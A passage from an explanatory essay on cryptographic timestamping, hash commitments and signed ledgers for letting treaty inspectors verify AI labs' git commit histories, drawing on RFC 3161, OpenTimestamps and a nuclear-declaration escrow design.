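A standard known as RFC 3161 uses the hash and signature from this design but not the links. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, describe how a client gets a timestamp from a service called a timestamp authority. For a commit, the steps are:

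1. The lab hashes the text of its head commit and sends the hash to the authority with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The authority checks the hash function and the hash's length but never sees the commit. It adds the time and a serial number, signs everything with a key it uses only for timestamps, and returns the result, called a token.
3. The lab checks the signature, and checks that the token contains its hash and nonce. The nonce shows that the token isn't a copy of an earlier response.
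4. Later, the inspector hashes the commit again, compares the result with the token, and checks the authority's signature and certificate.

The token can also include the accuracy of its time. If the time is 09:12:40 with an accuracy of one second, the commit existed by 09:12:41. A lab that promptly requested a token for every commit could establish the latest possible date of each one to within a minute. If it requests a token late, that date is still correct but less precise.

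The inspector has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and the security of its key. The standard allows an organisation to run its own authority, but a token from the lab's own server would prove nothing. Anyone who steals an authority's key can sign tokens with past dates, so nobody can rely on the genuine tokens signed with that key either. Adams and colleagues suggest keeping a record of all tokens issued or getting a second token from another authority.

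Zeitgitter is a similar service for git that adds its timestamps to a repository as signed tags or commits. Anyone can run a server, but the project says an independent server gives the strongest evidence because its operator is less likely to collude.

Timestamps also have to remain reliable after the cryptography behind them is broken. The warnings of December 2026 could affect tokens signed with elliptic-curve keys. The lab can renew a token by getting a new timestamp with a stronger method before anyone can forge the old one. The new timestamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate. If it covered only the certificate and the old hash function later failed, someone who had prepared two documents with the same hash could use the certificate for either. The 1991 paper recommended stamping only the certificate, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues corrected.

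### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps replaces the authority with Bitcoin's public chain of blocks. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, released a public test version in 2016. It works like this:

1. The lab's software hashes a file, adds a random number and hashes the result again. It sends this second hash to public servers called calendars.
2. Each calendar combines the hashes it receives within a second into a tree and returns a partial proof.
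3. Within a few hours, the calendar puts a single hash covering many requests into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. The lab's software downloads the rest of the proof, which lists every step from the file to the header of a Bitcoin block.
5. The inspector repeats the steps and compares the result with the header, using a copy of the Bitcoin chain from outside the lab.

Nobody has to trust the calendars, because they can't forge a complete proof. They can withhold data or go offline, which makes a partial proof useless. The inspector does have to trust that nobody can rewrite Bitcoin's chain and that its block times are roughly right. Todd says they are very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. This is precise enough for weekly anchors but not for deciding whether a commit came just before a midnight deadline.

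*(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018) proposes using both kinds of anchor to narrow this uncertainty. A verifier has a timestamp authority stamp the newest block's header, then publishes the stamp in the chain. The next block must then have been created between two stamped messages, regardless of the time its miner gives.

OpenTimestamps also works with signed commits. Git runs a substitute for the GnuPG signing program, and the substitute makes the signature, timestamps it and stores the proof after it in the commit. When Todd used this for a software release in September 2016, the signature gave the time as 02:40:18, and the Bitcoin timestamp showed that the signature existed by 02:45:43. Without the Bitcoin timestamp, an inspector would have only the key holder's word for when the signature was made.

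Todd warns that someone can stamp two conflicting versions of a record and later show whichever is more convenient. A lab could do this with its history every week, and each version would have a valid proof. The inspector therefore needs to receive one root from the lab at each deadline, rather than just accept the timestamps the lab produces during an investigation. An outside timestamp on that root then proves its date to everyone else.

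### Rewriting history after the inspector has its hash

Suppose the lab alters Doe's commit on 2 November. Rebuilding the later commits takes minutes at most, but unless the change uses a file collision prepared in advance, they all get new IDs. The branch then no longer contains H, whose ID the inspector has had since 19 October, so the inspector will discover the rewrite at the next comparison.

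The anchors also show roughly where the change begins. If the head hash from 12 October is still in the history and the one from 19 October isn't, the lab added the first missing commit between those two collections.

Labs sometimes have good reasons to rewrite old commits, such as removing a password or converting to SHA-256. An inspection agreement could allow this if the lab:

- records the reason, the date and who approved the change
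- keeps the old commits, with a ref pointing to them so that git's cleanup doesn't delete them
- supplies a table of old and new commit IDs
- lets the inspector compare the two versions on site

If an old commit contains a leaked password, the lab can change the password and keep the commit. If the law requires the lab to delete personal data, the inspector should compare the versions before the lab deletes it.

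A lab might claim that it lost the old commits by accident. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that under nuclear agreements, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make it a violation in itself. An agreement on code should treat a lab's failure to produce a commit whose hash it has handed over in the same way. Otherwise, a dishonest lab would be safer losing the commit than showing it.

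Permanently recording every version of an unfinished branch would take a lot of work for little benefit, so the strict rules could cover only main and release branches. The lab could keep replaced commits from other branches for a fixed period.

### What anchors can't show

Anchors do little to verify the dates of commits from before the first exchange. The head hash collected on 12 October would prove that years of earlier commits existed by that morning, but the lab could have made them all the night before. Older hashes might survive elsewhere, such as in outside companies' server logs.

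The lab could also do banned work in a hidden repository and copy it into the main branch later. Replaying a prepared series of commits on top of the latest random value takes seconds. The anchors would then show when the lab added the commits but not when it did the work. Anchors do make a gradual history slower to fake. A lab could otherwise invent three months of development in an afternoon, but with weekly anchors it has to release the prepared commits over three months and decide on the story before it knows what the inspector will ask.

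The lab can cover every branch it declares by hashing a full list of refs, but an inspector can't use that list to find a repository the lab left out. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, since large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people.

They also describe how employees could check the lab's declarations privately. The lab puts its declared code on a supervised computer, and an employee looks at the parts related to their work. The inspector can't see the screen but can take a hash from the computer to check that the employee saw the version the lab declared elsewhere. An employee who knew that the lab was using different code could then report it. The check fails if everyone who knows about the deception is loyal enough to lie.

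A hash held outside the lab doesn't prove who wrote a commit, because the author name may have been false when the hash was made. But if the commit names Doe, the lab can't later substitute another employee without changing the hash, even if Doe turns out to be a poor witness.

### What a hash reveals

A lab may worry that the hashes will expose its work to a rival government. Nobody can reconstruct an unknown program from its hash, but anyone who can guess the exact input can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

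Guessing the content behind a hash is easy when there are few possibilities. If a file contains only the number of chips in a training run, and that number is below 100,000, a computer can hash every possible version in well under a second. Even a head hash can be vulnerable if someone knows the previous commit and guesses the change, the author and the message. If the author and committer dates are the same, there are only 604,800 possible times in a week, and a computer can try them all in about a second. A former employee might confirm a routine version update this way, but not a large piece of new code.

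Hashes can also reveal information without any guessing. If the head hash is the same two weeks in a row, nobody has added to the branch. If it matches a public commit, outsiders can tell which open-source project the lab has copied. Adams and colleagues note that anyone who sees two timestamps with the same hash can infer that both cover the same data.

The lab can prevent all this by adding a secret random number, called a salt, before hashing:

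```
commitment = SHA-256(salt, head hash)
```

With a new 256-bit salt each time, nobody can test guesses at the head hash, and two commitments to the same hash look unrelated. Cryptographers call this property hiding. At an inspection, the lab opens the commitment by revealing the salt and the head hash, and the inspector repeats the calculation. The commitment is also binding, meaning the lab can't open it to a different head hash without finding a collision in SHA-256. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that AI companies make similar commitments to their training data and open them for regulators.

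OpenTimestamps adds its random number for the same reason, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. If a lab loses a salt, it can't open the commitment, so the inspector should treat a lost salt like a missing commit. Salts matter most when the lab publishes its commitments or sends them to other governments. An inspector with full access to the code learns little more from an unsalted hash.

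### An escrow for treaty declarations

Arms-control researchers have proposed using cryptographic commitments to solve a similar problem with military secrets. The United States has wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites before disarmament, but North Korea might fear giving an enemy a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a way for North Korea to commit to the full list at the start and reveal one site at a time.

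The design covers a map of North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, one minute of latitude and longitude apart. Each point has its own leaf in a hash tree. There, North Korea would put a commitment either to the details of a site or to a statement that there isn't one. It would publish only the root of the tree, which could be as short as 64 hexadecimal digits. The researchers expected 100 to 200 real sites, but outsiders couldn't tell the commitments for those sites from the ones for empty points.

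Each site's commitment covers four things:

- a random number from North Korea, which prevents guessing
- a random number from the inspectors, which shows that the commitment is new
- basic facts, such as the type of site and its location
- the hash of a second message with more sensitive facts, such as the number of warheads

Before an inspection, North Korea would reveal the basic facts about one site and the hashes that connect it to the root. It could reveal the second message later. Inspectors would then visit to check whether the information was true, since the commitment shows only that North Korea hadn't changed it.

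The grid also helps inspectors look for missing sites. If the United States suspected a particular place, it could ask North Korea to open the commitment for those coordinates. If North Korea had declared the place empty, inspectors would make a special visit. The risk of a visit gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

For regular declarations, Philippe and colleagues propose that the state sign each commitment together with a hash of the previous one. The state then can't deny an earlier declaration or quietly replace it. They also suggest combining two hash functions, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment stays secure as long as either function does.

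### A signed ledger of a lab's code

Scher cites this escrow when suggesting a signed ledger of AI companies' code for later audit. The suggestion is one sentence long and doesn't include a design, but the parts already described could fit together like this:

1. Each week, the lab lists every repository's refs and the object IDs they point to. It adds the inspector's latest random value and a new salt to each list.
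2. It hashes the lists and combines the hashes into a tree.
3. It signs the root together with a hash of the previous week's signed root, and gives the result to the inspector.
4. During an audit, the inspector chooses a repository and a week. The lab opens that part of the tree and shows the matching code on site.

The lab's control of its own keys is less of a problem here than with commits, because a signature on the ledger is meant to bind the lab itself, whichever employee or machine produced it. The inspector should register the lab's public key in person, so that the lab can't later say the key belonged to someone else.

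The ledger would fix one weakness in ordinary recordkeeping, where a lab can revise its files before handing them over. Making sure the record is complete is harder than in the North Korean case. Every place in a country has a position on the grid, but there is no fixed list of places where a repository could be. A lab can also copy a repository to a new disk in minutes, and satellites could not watch for that as they could for missiles moving between sites.

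As a partial substitute, the lab could record the serial number of every disk and laptop capable of holding code, along with hashes of the repositories on each device. If an inspector then found a device that wasn't in the ledger, the lab would have broken the agreement, even if it had already erased the code on it.
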